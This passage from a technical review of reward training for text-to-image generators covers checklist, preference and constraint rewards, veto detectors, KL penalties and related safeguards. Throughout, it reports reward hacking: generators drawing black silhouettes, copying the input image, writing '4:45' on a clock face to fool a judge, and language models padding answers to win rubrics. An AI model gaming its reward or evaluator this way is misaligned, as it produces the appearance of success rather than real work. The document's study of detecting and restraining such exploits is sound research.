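*Arena-T2I Hard*, an earlier paper from the same group, found a similar but much milder trade-off on weaker generators. Training FLUX.1-dev on the checklist alone for 1,250 steps raised the checklist score by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%, so the preference score seems to have helped the generator learn content as well as looks. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone for 1,000 steps raised HPSv3 by 33% and lowered the checklist score by about 14%.

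*Arena-T2I Hard* also tried replacing PickScore with about ten checklist questions per prompt on rendering, lighting, colour and composition. The share of all questions passed, including those on content, was the only reward. On 1,000 prompts, the generator trained this way had a 48.3% win rate against the one trained on PickScore and the content checklist, which is nearly a tie. The checklist-only FLUX.2-dev may therefore have failed because its questions covered only content, but the broader checklist required about ten times as much computation, and nobody has tried it on FLUX.2-dev.

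### How generators game the questions

With the content checklist as its only reward, FLUX.2-dev produced washed-out pictures with little detail. No question rewarded fine detail, so the generator could drop it without lowering its reward. It also dropped requested styles and scenery, even though the checklist has questions about them. This may be partly because the judge accepts a weak version of a style, or because the optimizer lowers the score on one question to raise it on several others.

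An independent project produced a more extreme case. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, trained a reward model to score how well an image follows its prompt. For the training data, a language model wrote a checklist for each prompt, and a larger vision-language model used it to assign the scores. The finished reward model gives only an overall score. When this score was the only reward, the image generator behaved as expected on long prompts, but for short prompts that only named objects, it learned to draw black shadows of the objects. The outline of a cat arguably satisfies the prompt "a cat", and a score for prompt-following need not reward details the prompt doesn't mention, such as fur.

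To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues multiply the prompt-following score $F$ by a factor that depends on image quality $Q$, with both scores between 0 and 1:

$$R = F\,(0.4 + 0.6\,Q)$$

A picture of a shadow with perfect prompt-following and a quality score of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.46. An ordinary picture of a cat with 0.9 for prompt-following and 0.8 for quality gets 0.79. A beautiful picture of the wrong animal, with 0.2 for prompt-following and 1 for quality, gets only 0.2, so quality can't make up for missing content.

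They had already run into the same problem in image editing. Their first reward averaged a score for carrying out the instruction and a score for leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The generator learned to return the original image almost untouched, because that was the easier way to earn reward. Raising the instruction score's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 helped only slightly. They report that multiplying the two scores instead stopped the copying.

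A checklist can also encourage a generator to add too much, because it rewards what is present and doesn't penalize clutter. One of Ban and colleagues' prompts asks for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea. The generator trained on preference and the content checklist also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The horse makes it easier for the judge to answer yes to a question about toys, but it spoils the idea of the picture.

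Language models respond to such lists in much the same way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the medical experiment in which a trained model won on its rubric but lost on general quality. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including particular statements. The model's answers became more complete but less concise and less accurate.

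In these cases the judge's answers may all be correct, but a generator can also exploit wrong answers. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) searched for images that would make the judge answer yes to "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" and found one with "4:45" written on the clock face and the hands in the wrong position. The search took place during generation, without any training, but a trained generator could learn the same trick. Asking several narrower questions made the judge harder to fool in this case.

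A generator can also exploit ambiguous instructions. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) trains a generator on feedback from a vision-language model. It used a red line to show how thick a line in the image should be, but the generator sometimes made the line in the image red too.

The rate of wrong answers depends heavily on the judge. *Arena-T2I Hard* had a person answer 1,810 checklist questions about 100 images, then compared vision-language models' answers with the person's. Qwen3.5-27B, the judge it used in training, was right on 91.9% of the questions. Qwen3-VL-32B was about five points less accurate, mostly because it accepted details that were missing. It recognized 99% of the details that were present but identified only 49% of the missing ones as missing.

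The person answered no to about five questions per image. At these rates, Qwen3-VL-32B would wrongly accept two or three of the five missing details, while the better judges would accept about one. A generator trained against the more lenient judge could get much of its reward for objects its images only suggest.

A developer can watch for this during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on language models, has a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps, and tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects. With images, a rise in this share would probably reveal the written time on the clock face. It might not reveal the black cat, because a stronger judge could also accept that the picture shows a cat. Finding such failures requires judging the whole image without the checklist.

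### Gating the constraint checklist

Ban and colleagues wrote the constraint checklist to discourage clutter. Its questions are whether the image obeys each explicit prohibition in the prompt, keeps the specified background and style, and avoids prominent unrequested additions. A yes always means the image complies.

When this reward was applied to every prompt, the generator stopped adding decorations, but it also removed harmless background detail, since an empty background contains nothing unrequested and therefore passes. In one example, the whole background became flat white.

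The team therefore added a gate. Before training, a language model labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open to additions, and the constraint reward applies only to strict prompts. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "Cat in red moccasins" is open, so the generator may add a rug or a window without penalty. About 31% of the 10,000 training prompts were strict.

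Two members of the team labelled 400 prompts to check the gate. They agreed with the language model on whether a prompt was strict, which is the distinction the gate uses, in 89.5% of cases. However, they thought 20 of the 120 prompts that the model called strict allowed some freedom. At that rate, for one in six of the prompts where the constraint reward is active, it would discourage additions that the user might have welcomed.

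The gated constraint did better than the ungated one under both judges and with both preference scorers. Its advantage over no constraint is less certain. With the Arena preference model, it added 5.3 points over no constraint under Gemini but only 0.4 under GPT-5.4. With PickScore, it added 0.4 under Gemini and 7.4 under GPT-5.4. (Ban and colleagues' text gives the Gemini gains as 7.1 and 4.9 points, which doesn't match their table.) On the 791 outside prompts, the win rate was 0.556 without a constraint, 0.499 with the constraint applied to every prompt and 0.563 with the gate. The gate clearly prevents most of the harm the constraint would otherwise do, but the constraint's benefit varies with the judge and the prompts.

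### From failure audit to veto

The combined reward was still exploitable. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their best generator trained with the gated constraint and found two recurring kinds: garbled or unrequested lettering, and a drift toward photorealism when the prompt asked for another style.

They wrote one detector for lettering and another for photorealism. The lettering detector is a single question about the finished image, asked for every prompt. For the photorealism detector, the judge sees the new image beside the base model's, in both orders, and picks the one that looks more photographic. This detector has its own gate and applies only to prompts that name a non-photographic style.

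The detectors' answers then have to enter the reward. Ban and colleagues first standardize each score. If $r_i$ is image $i$'s raw score on one of the three rewards (preference, content checklist or constraint), they compute

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation over the current batch, so an average image gets 0.

Let $v_i$ be 1 if any detector that applies to the prompt finds its exploit in image $i$, and 0 otherwise. The veto changes only the preference score:

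$$\bar z_i^{\,\text{pref}} = z_i^{\,\text{pref}} - v_i \max\bigl(z_i^{\,\text{pref}},\,0\bigr)$$

The detection of an exploit reduces a positive preference score to zero and leaves a negative one alone. The total reward is

$$R_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{pref}} + z_i^{\,\text{check}} + g_i\, z_i^{\,\text{constr}}$$

where $g_i$ is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 for any other. All three parts have equal weight.

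Suppose the generator draws two images for a strict prompt. Image A is attractive but has garbled lettering, and image B is plainer and clean.

| | Preference | Checklist | Constraint | Total without veto | Total with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, exploit detected | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| Image B, no exploit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The veto turns A's lead of 0.6 into a lead of 1.2 for B. DiffusionNFT then turns each total into a weight between 0 and 1. Ban and colleagues' version subtracts the average total for the prompt, divides by the spread of the batch's totals, and maps the range from −5 to 5 onto 0 to 1. If the spread is 1.5 and the group contains only these two images, the veto lowers A's weight from 0.52 to 0.46 and raises B's from 0.48 to 0.54. Training then pushes the generator slightly away from A and toward B.

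B's total didn't change, since a clean image earns no bonus. But training compares images within the group, so B still benefits when A loses reward. The veto removes the incentive to make dull images just because they are clean, but a generator can still gain from exploits the detector misses. If A's lettering were too small for the judge to detect, for example, A would keep its full preference score.

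The veto also has no effect on an image with a below-average preference score. An unattractive image with garbled text keeps its full reward, including anything the text earns from the content checklist. *CARE* (2026), a method for language models, is stricter. It multiplies the entire reward by zero when a response breaks any of its rules against hacking. A false alarm therefore does more harm, and the optimizer can't rank the responses that broke a rule because they all score zero.

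The evidence for the normalization step is weaker than for the veto. Ban and colleagues didn't test it separately. *Arena-T2I Hard* compared training with and without it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, standardizing within each prompt's group instead of over the batch. The normalized version won 51.3% of the comparisons overall, which could easily be chance. It lost on prompt-following, 42.8% to 57.2%, though that figure comes from a keyword search through the judge's written reasons that left 30% to 40% of the verdicts unclassified.

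### A veto compared with a fourth reward

An alternative to a veto is to reward clean images directly. Ban and colleagues tested this by adding the detectors' results as another reward with a weight of 1.

| Use of the detectors | Gemini, Arena | GPT-5.4, Arena | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| Added reward | 0.526 | 0.473 | 0.419 | 0.411 |
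| Veto without gate | 0.559 | 0.500 | 0.570 | 0.552 |
| Veto with gate | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.585 |

The added reward did much worse than the gated veto in every column, and worse than having no detectors. On the 791 outside prompts, the added reward scored 0.467 and the veto scored 0.563.

Standardization may explain part of this. Suppose a detector finds its exploit in 10% of a batch's images, and its result is standardized like the other scores. The clean images then get +0.33 and the flagged ones, including image A, get −3, which lowers A's total from 1.7 to −1.3. A third image with no garbled text but poor looks and several missing objects might have a total of −1.3 before the bonus and about −1.0 after it. The added reward therefore ranks this poor image above A, whereas under the veto A would score −0.1 and stay well ahead. The gap between clean and flagged scores widens as training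 makes an exploit rarer, so an image flagged by mistake would lose more reward. A smaller weight would reduce the effect, but Ban and colleagues tested only a weight of 1.

The gate on the detectors mattered more with the Arena preference model than with PickScore. Without a gate, the photorealism detector also penalizes the generator for producing photographic images when the prompt asks for them.

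Even the gated veto didn't raise the overall win rate. Gemini's figure with the Arena model was 0.635 with detectors and 0.642 without, a difference well within the margin of error. The reasons for winning did change. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of wins with detectors and 3% without, and prompt-following for 16% with and 9% without, while the generator trained without detectors won more often on composition and style. The detectors seem to have shifted what the generator was good at. Two detectors written after one audit can't cover every exploit that might emerge in the next run, so a developer who uses them should also examine the new generator's failures.

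### Averaging two trained generators

The two generators had different strengths, so Ban and colleagues combined them. Training had changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the base model's weights alone. The team averaged the changes from the run with detectors and the run without them in equal parts, and did no further training.

With the Arena preference model, the averaged generator scored 0.660 under Gemini, compared with 0.642 and 0.635 for the two generators it came from. With PickScore, the gain was larger, from 0.581 and 0.571 to 0.626. On the 791 outside prompts, the averaged generator scored 0.601 and the others each scored 0.563.

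The two generators failed mostly on different prompts. The one trained without detectors clearly lost to the base model on 204 of the 1,000 prompts and the one trained with detectors on 234, but only 92 of these prompts were the same. If a clear loss means losing in both presentation orders, the win rates imply that Gemini's verdict changed with the order on about 31% of the prompts for the first generator and 26% for the second. Many of the half points in these win rates would then come from inconsistent verdicts.

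Averaging two checkpoints from the same run gave only 0.644, so Ban and colleagues attribute the gain to combining different rewards. But part of the gain could come from undoing some overoptimization. If two sets of changes are equally large and point in unrelated directions, their average is only about 71% as large as either, which moves the generator back toward the base model. The changes in two checkpoints from one run point in similar directions, so averaging shrinks them much less. Scaling down one generator's changes by the same amount as averaging across rewards does would test this explanation.

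### The same recipe on Ideogram-4

Ban and colleagues repeated the main comparison on Ideogram-4, a 9.3-billion-parameter generator known for accurate lettering. Reward training made its lettering less accurate, so they added a lettering reward to every run, including those labelled preference only.

| Training reward | Gemini, Arena | GPT-5.4, Arena | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
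| Preference only | 0.266 | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.403 |
| Preference and checklist | 0.401 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.451 |
| The same, with gated constraint | 0.553 | 0.623 | 0.537 | 0.525 |

Training on preference alone did far more damage to this generator than to FLUX.2-dev, and this time both judges' ratings showed it. Adding the checklist gave mixed results. With the Arena model, the generator ended up worse than the base model according to Gemini but better according to GPT-5.4, and with PickScore the results were reversed. Only training with the gated constraint beat the base model with both preference models and according to both judges. The team saw no clear exploits in the resulting images, so it didn't add detectors.

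The results on both generators come from one training run per reward. With only the training prompts changed, FLUX.2-dev scored 3.6 points lower when trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts than on 10,000 filtered ones. Differences of a few points between rewards could shrink or reverse with another seed, but the failures of the checklist-only reward, the staged recipe and the added detector reward are probably too large to be due to the seed.

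### What human voters preferred

Ban and colleagues entered their best generators in Arena's public leaderboard, where voters don't know which generator made each image. The base FLUX.2-dev scored 1133, the version trained with the gated constraint scored 1190, and the averaged version scored 1202.

Leaderboard scores follow the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The averaged version's expected win rate against the base model is

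$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(1202-1133)/400}} \approx 0.60$$

If the two scores' margins of 13 and 14 points are independent 95% margins, the expected win rate is between about 57% and 62%, which falls between GPT-5.4's estimate of 57% and Gemini's of 66%. Ideogram-4 improved from 1204 to 1224, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. The 12-point gain from averaging is too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the scores.

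Leaderboard voters preferred the trained generators, but we can't tell how much the checklists contributed, because no generator trained only on preference or only on a checklist took part. The test also suits this recipe unusually well, because Arena runs the leaderboard, its voters' choices trained the preference model, and its users wrote the training prompts. People with other tastes or needs might see a smaller improvement.

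*Arena-T2I Hard* reports a more direct human comparison, using the weaker Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Voters compared its generator, trained on both PickScore and the content checklist, with generators trained on other rewards.

| Opponent | Votes | Share for PickScore and checklist |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward only | 223 | 95.5% |
| Four preference scorers combined | 242 | 70.2% |
| HPSv3 only | 189 | 63.0% |
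| PickScore only | 274 | 56.2% |
| Base model | 760 | 55.9% |

The comparison with PickScore alone is the fairest test of adding a checklist, because both generators trained on the same preference score. Even if all 274 votes were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 62%, so the checklist may not have a real advantage. The generator trained on four combined scorers lost to the checklist-trained one by much more than the PickScore one did, even though its reward had more parts than PickScore alone. Voters favoured the checklist-trained generator over the base model by almost the same margin as over the PickScore one, which suggests they saw little change in image quality after 1,000 steps on PickScore alone.

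## Whether a better protected single score does as well

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore plus a checklist won only 56% of votes against PickScore alone, and the true advantage may be close to zero. Using a single score may therefore not be the main problem. Images may instead get worse because training maximizes the score too hard and moves the generator too far from the images on which the scorer is reliable. Two earlier results support this explanation: different optimizers did different amounts of damage at the same aesthetic score, and people's verdict on video generators trained with VideoAlign depended on the safeguard used. A developer who accepts this explanation would keep the preference score and restrain the training.

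### Staying close to the base model

The most common restraint is a KL penalty, which subtracts $\beta$ times the generator's KL divergence from the base model from the average reward. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a known result to show what the penalty does to any two images for a prompt. If training reached its optimum, the ratio of their probabilities would be

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{base}}(x_2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{R(x_1)-R(x_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

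A strong penalty keeps the trained generator from producing rare exploits often. Suppose the base model produces an oversaturated fox, $x_1$, a thousand times less often than an ordinary one, $x_2$, and the scorer rates $x_1$ higher by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained generator still produces $x_1$ about 370 times less often than $x_2$. With the weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.01$, it produces $x_1$ about 22 times more often than $x_2$.

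If the base model draws two images equally often and the scorer prefers the worse one, the penalty can't stop training from favouring the worse image. The exponential in the same formula is above 1 for every $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ only weakens the effect. Malformed objects may be such a case, since HPS rated the clean image higher in only 53% of Hong and colleagues' pairs. The penalty should help most with errors the scorer makes on unusual images.

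The penalty also slows learning that the developer wants. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a generator to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 28% after training without the penalty and 9% after training with $\beta = 0.04$.

Early stopping keeps a checkpoint from before the held-out reward starts to fall. It costs almost nothing, but it works only if the held-out reward can detect the damage. The third simple remedy scales back what the generator has learned. If a LoRA adapter has added a learned change $BA$ to a layer's original weights $W_0$, a developer can reduce the change after training by using

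$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

with $\alpha$ between 0, the base model, and 1, the fully trained one. In 2023, Clark and colleagues compared this scaling with a KL penalty and early stopping, and found scaling the most effective against overoptimization. It also lets the developer try several strengths without training again. For small changes, the generator's predictions shift roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, so the KL divergence falls with $\alpha^2$. Halving the learned change would cut the divergence to about a quarter.

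### Penalizing only the suspicious images

GARDO, a method by He and colleagues, is meant to keep the KL penalty's protection without slowing the whole run. It applies the penalty only to images whose training reward seems suspiciously high. To find them, it computes the share of the batch that each image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other scorers, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets a value of $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$, while one that does well on all three might get 0.10. At first, the penalty applies to the 10% of images with the highest values, and that percentage then rises or falls with the average value.

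GARDO also replaces the reference model from which it measures divergence with the current generator after at most 100 gradient steps, or sooner if the divergence passes a threshold. This keeps the penalty from outweighing the reward, but the penalty no longer limits the generator's total distance from the base model.

The last part of GARDO is a diversity bonus. A vision network turns each image into a vector, and GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance to the most similar image in the group. These distances are usually well below 1, so the formula as printed usually shrinks positive advantages, especially for near-duplicates. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged, so being unusual doesn't help a bad image.

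He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two rewards, text rendering and GenEval. The table leaves out two of their held-out scorers, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, because GARDO uses both during training.

| Training | Steps | Training reward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text rendering: base model | | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 |
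| No penalty, no division by spread | 600 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 |
| KL penalty, no division by spread | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 |
| GenEval: base model | | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty, no division by spread | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

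GARDO reached nearly the same training reward as unrestrained training and avoided most of the damage, but its HPSv3 score still ended below the base model's after GenEval training and after the longer text-rendering run. The ordinary KL penalty gave higher held-out scores than GARDO but a much smaller gain on the task. Dropping the division by the group's spread recovered little of the loss.

Both of these training rewards check content, as a checklist does, rather than scoring preference, so the table mainly shows that restraint helps with narrow rewards of that kind. He and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, which is a preference score, and report that GARDO got better held-out scores than Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. Their pictures show ordinary training adding details that the prompt didn't need, but they report no human ratings for any run. GARDO is also a protected single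 score only in a narrow sense, because it needs two other scorers to decide which images to restrain.

### Repairing the clip

Flow-GRPO already has a safeguard called clipping, but Wang and colleagues found in *GRPO-Guard* that it hardly worked for good images. At each denoising step, the optimizer divides the probability that the new generator gives the step by the probability that the old generator gives it. If an image has a positive advantage, clipping should stop the optimizer from raising the step's probability further once this ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$. If the advantage is negative, clipping should stop the optimizer from lowering the probability further once the ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$.

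For a generator that adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ at each step, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log r_t = -\frac{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta\mu \cdot \varepsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the old and new generators' average predictions. The first term is never positive, and Wang and colleagues found that it pulled the ratios below 1. Steps from good images therefore never reached the upper limit in their measurements, and the optimizer could keep reinforcing them.

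The first term alone doesn't explain the shift, because a true probability ratio averages exactly 1 over samples from the old generator, whatever that term is. The shift probably arises because the code averages the log-probabilities of an image's many values instead of summing them. Averaging over $n$ values divides the first term by $n$ but the variance of the random second term by $n^2$. The occasional high ratios from the random term then no longer offset the first term, so the average ratio falls below 1.

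*GRPO-Guard* removes the first term and multiplies the rest by $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$. The result is centred on zero and varies less from step to step, so one clipping range works for every step. Gradients at some steps were also about 20 times as large as at others, so the method reweights the steps, which reduced the ratio to about 2.5.

The next table compares ordinary training with the corrected version after the same number of steps. The base model's composite held-out score is 1.

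| Generator and training reward | Training reward, ordinary | Training reward, corrected | Composite, ordinary | Composite, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
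| FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The corrected runs used lower learning rates, which could account for some of the difference. But they reached about the same training rewards as the ordinary runs, so they didn't avoid damage just by learning less. Wang and colleagues also trained both versions on text rendering with a KL penalty. The penalty slowed ordinary training considerably, and the corrected version still got higher held-out scores.

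Human evaluators clearly preferred the corrected generators for image quality and overall quality after training on GenEval and text rendering. They did not evaluate the generators trained on PickScore, the only preference score used as a training reward. For PickScore, Wang and colleagues show pictures in which the correction restored varied faces and normal body proportions.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't remove reward hacking caused by the reward model's errors. They suggest fixing those errors with a larger and more comprehensive reward model, although it would make training slower and more expensive.

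### Subtracting the score for an unwanted prompt

A different kind of protection changes how training uses the scorer. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*. They calibrated an image's score against its scores for contrasting prompts. If an image scores about as high for "a blue sofa" as for "a red sofa", its score depends little on the colour, so the calibrated reward is low.

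Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, use contrasting prompts to cancel the scorer's biases. Their method, SRPO, scores each image twice, once with a phrase such as "Realistic photo" before the prompt and once with an unwanted alternative such as "CG Render". In a CLIP-style scorer, the reward is

$$R(x) = f(x)^{\top}(C_1 - C_2)$$

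where $f(x)$ is the image vector and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the vectors of the two prompts. Suppose a fox picture scores 0.30 with the first prompt and 0.28 with the second. If stronger colours raise both scores by 0.03, the difference stays at 0.02 and the generator gains nothing.

SRPO also changes the optimizer. Direct backpropagation usually trains only the last denoising steps, because an image predicted from an early, noisy step is too inaccurate to score. Shen and colleagues instead add noise to a finished image and let the generator remove a small part of it. They can remove the rest exactly because they know what noise they added. This lets them train the early steps and give the late ones less weight. When they trained only the late steps, people saw more images that were oversaturated, too smooth or poorly detailed.

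All the trained versions of FLUX.1-dev below used HPSv2.1 as the reward. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in rating images for 500 prompts. The last two columns give the percentage of images rated excellent. "Direct-Align" is Shen and colleagues' optimizer with the ordinary score.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Realism | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
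| None (base model) | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Clark and colleagues' method | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 0.636 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 0.668 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 0.665 | 38.9 | 29.4 |

The four methods that used the ordinary score raised all three preference scores, but people rated slightly fewer of their images excellent overall. SRPO's gain is far too large to be due to chance. Direct-Align didn't produce it, so most of the gain must have come from the changed reward.

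Shen and colleagues take the unchanged HPSv2.1 score as a sign that SRPO resists score inflation, but the subtraction removes most of the original reward along with its biases. Both prompts name the fox, so showing one adds little to an image's reward, and the GenEval score fell slightly. The remaining reward is mainly for looking like a photograph, and two of the annotators' criteria were realism and detail. The result shows that a preference scorer can be used to train for a chosen quality without the usual damage, but not that the whole preference score is now safe to maximize.

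The developer also has to choose phrases that the scorer handles well. "Cyberpunk" was rare in HPSv2.1's training data, and training toward that style produced grid-like artifacts. SRPO's training took only about ten minutes on 32 GPUs, so the effect of longer training is unknown.

### Flattening sharp peaks in the score

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image's pixels alter a classifier's output. If a small change can raise a score sharply, the gain probably has little to do with quality. They therefore replace the score with the lowest score in an image's immediate neighbourhood:

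$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho} r(x+\delta)$$

If image A scores 0.80 but drops to 0.50 after a tiny change, and image B scores 0.75 and drops only to 0.73, the flattened reward ranks B higher. Checking every possible tiny change would be impossible, so the method takes one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. It makes a similar small change to the generator's weights, computes the gradient at these worse weights, and applies the resulting update to the original weights.

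Kim and Sim offer evidence that sharpness matters. As they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, the sharpness of the reward had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. But these measurements come from successive stages of training, and any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions during a run will have a strong negative correlation.

The held-out results are good but hard to interpret. With AlignProp, ordinary training lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, a mild sign of overoptimization, while training on the flattened reward raised it to 21.53. But the HPSv2.1 score, which is on the same scale as the training reward, reached 32.0 with flattening and only 24.9 without it. Flattening seems to have made the optimizer more effective as well as less prone to overoptimization, so the two runs weren't optimized to the same degree. With ReFL, which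 raised the held-out scores even without protection, flattening increased PickScore only slightly, from 21.96 to 22.13.

In one study, 17 people chose the flattened version 57% to 65% of the time for looks and 57% to 68% of the time for prompt-following, across two generators and two training methods. Kim and Sim call this only supporting evidence, because the study was too small for definite conclusions.

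### More votes behind the score

A developer can also improve the scorer itself. As Ban and colleagues increased their preference model's training data from 10,000 pairs to more than five million, the trained FLUX.2-dev's win rate against the base model rose from 0.537 to 0.642. That gain is nearly as large as the one from adding the checklist and gated constraint to the largest preference model, which raised the win rate from 0.507 to 0.642.

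But Ban and colleagues measured the effect of more data with the checklist and constraint already in the reward. Their experiment therefore shows that a structured reward benefits from a better preference score, but not how much a preference score would benefit when used alone. In one comparison that favours structure, the combined reward with 10,000 pairs (0.537) did at least as well as the preference score alone with five million (0.507), although the difference could be chance.

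### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a well-protected preference score with a checklist or other structured reward at equal distance from the base model. The closest is from He et al., who compared GARDO with an unrestrained reward made of 80% text rendering, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward. Text rendering improved more slowly with the mixture, as expected when a fifth of the reward is for something else. They show only the text-rendering reward for this run, so we can't tell which images were better.

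Without such a comparison, the advantage of structured rewards has two possible explanations. A checklist may detect faults that a preference score misses, in which case keeping the generator close to the base model can't replace it. Or it may help mostly because its noisy answers and capped score keep the generator closer to the base model, in which case scaling back the weights after ordinary training might work as well for far less money.

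The two approaches can also be combined. Early stopping, weight scaling, a KL penalty, corrected clipping and GARDO work with any reward that outputs a number. Ye and colleagues' video results show that a reward with several parts can need such protection too. Kim and Sim's version of flattening requires a differentiable reward, so it could work with a judge's probability of "yes" but not with a count of answers. SRPO's subtraction requires a scorer that responds to changes in the prompt.

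A fair test would therefore train the same generator four times, on a preference score and on a structured reward, each with and without the same protection. It should measure every distance from the original base model, because GARDO keeps updating its reference model. If two runs end at different distances, scaling their learned weights can bring those distances closer before people compare the images. If the structured reward still does better when both runs are protected and equally far from the base model, its advantage can't come only from staying closer to that model.

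## Diversity and style

A generator can lose variety even if every image it produces is good. For "a fox asleep on a red sofa", it might produce a fine watercolour with the same pose and lighting every time. Preference scores and checklists both rate one image at a time, so neither can detect the repetition. A checklist may still preserve more variety than a preference score, because it often gives equally correct images the same reward.

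### Why repetition costs nothing

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, divide a generator's images for a prompt into kinds, such as different styles or compositions. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the images and earns an average reward of $\bar r_k$, the expected reward is

$$J = \sum_k w_k\,\bar r_k$$

This sum has no term that compares one image with another. Four identical images of a fox, each with a reward of 0.9, have the same average reward as four different fox images with 0.9 each. Replacing the preference score with ten questions, a written analysis or a fault map changes the values of $\bar r_k$ but not the form of the sum.

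In the paper's model of training, the shares change at the rate

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\,(\bar r_k - J)$$

so kinds that earn more than the average grow and the others shrink. If two equally common kinds earn 0.80 and 0.79, the ratio of their shares grows as $e^{0.01t}$ and reaches 20 to 1 at $t = 300$. A small gap in reward delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If the two rewards are exactly equal, the ratio stays at 1.

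Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) had already proved in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that maximizing reward without restraint ends with a single image per prompt. They conclude that maximizing expected reward causes the collapse, whatever the quality of the scorer. This would explain why Clark and colleagues couldn't prevent collapse by randomly switching off parts of their scorer, since that only creates another reward with its own best image.

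The proof assumes that one image scores higher than all others. If many images tie for the top score, as they can on a checklist, any mixture of them is optimal. A checklist therefore neither forces the generator to collapse nor penalizes it for collapsing.

### Measuring variety

The usual measure is the average distance between pairs of images,

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

where $n$ is the number of images. For the distance $d$, researchers often use LPIPS, which compares two images' neural-network features location by location. Moving the fox to the other end of the sofa can therefore count as a large difference, and so can noise that varies from image to image. Another choice is DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgments of similarity.

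LPIPS and DreamSim can give quite different measurements of the same loss of diversity. In Kang and colleagues' experiment with a limited number of queries to the aesthetic score, one variant of SEIKO and one of their own method reached almost the same score, 7.80 and 7.87. SEIKO's images were 27% less varied by LPIPS (0.36 against 0.49) and 55% less by DreamSim (0.24 against 0.53). SEIKO trains with a KL penalty, so such a penalty doesn't guarantee variety.

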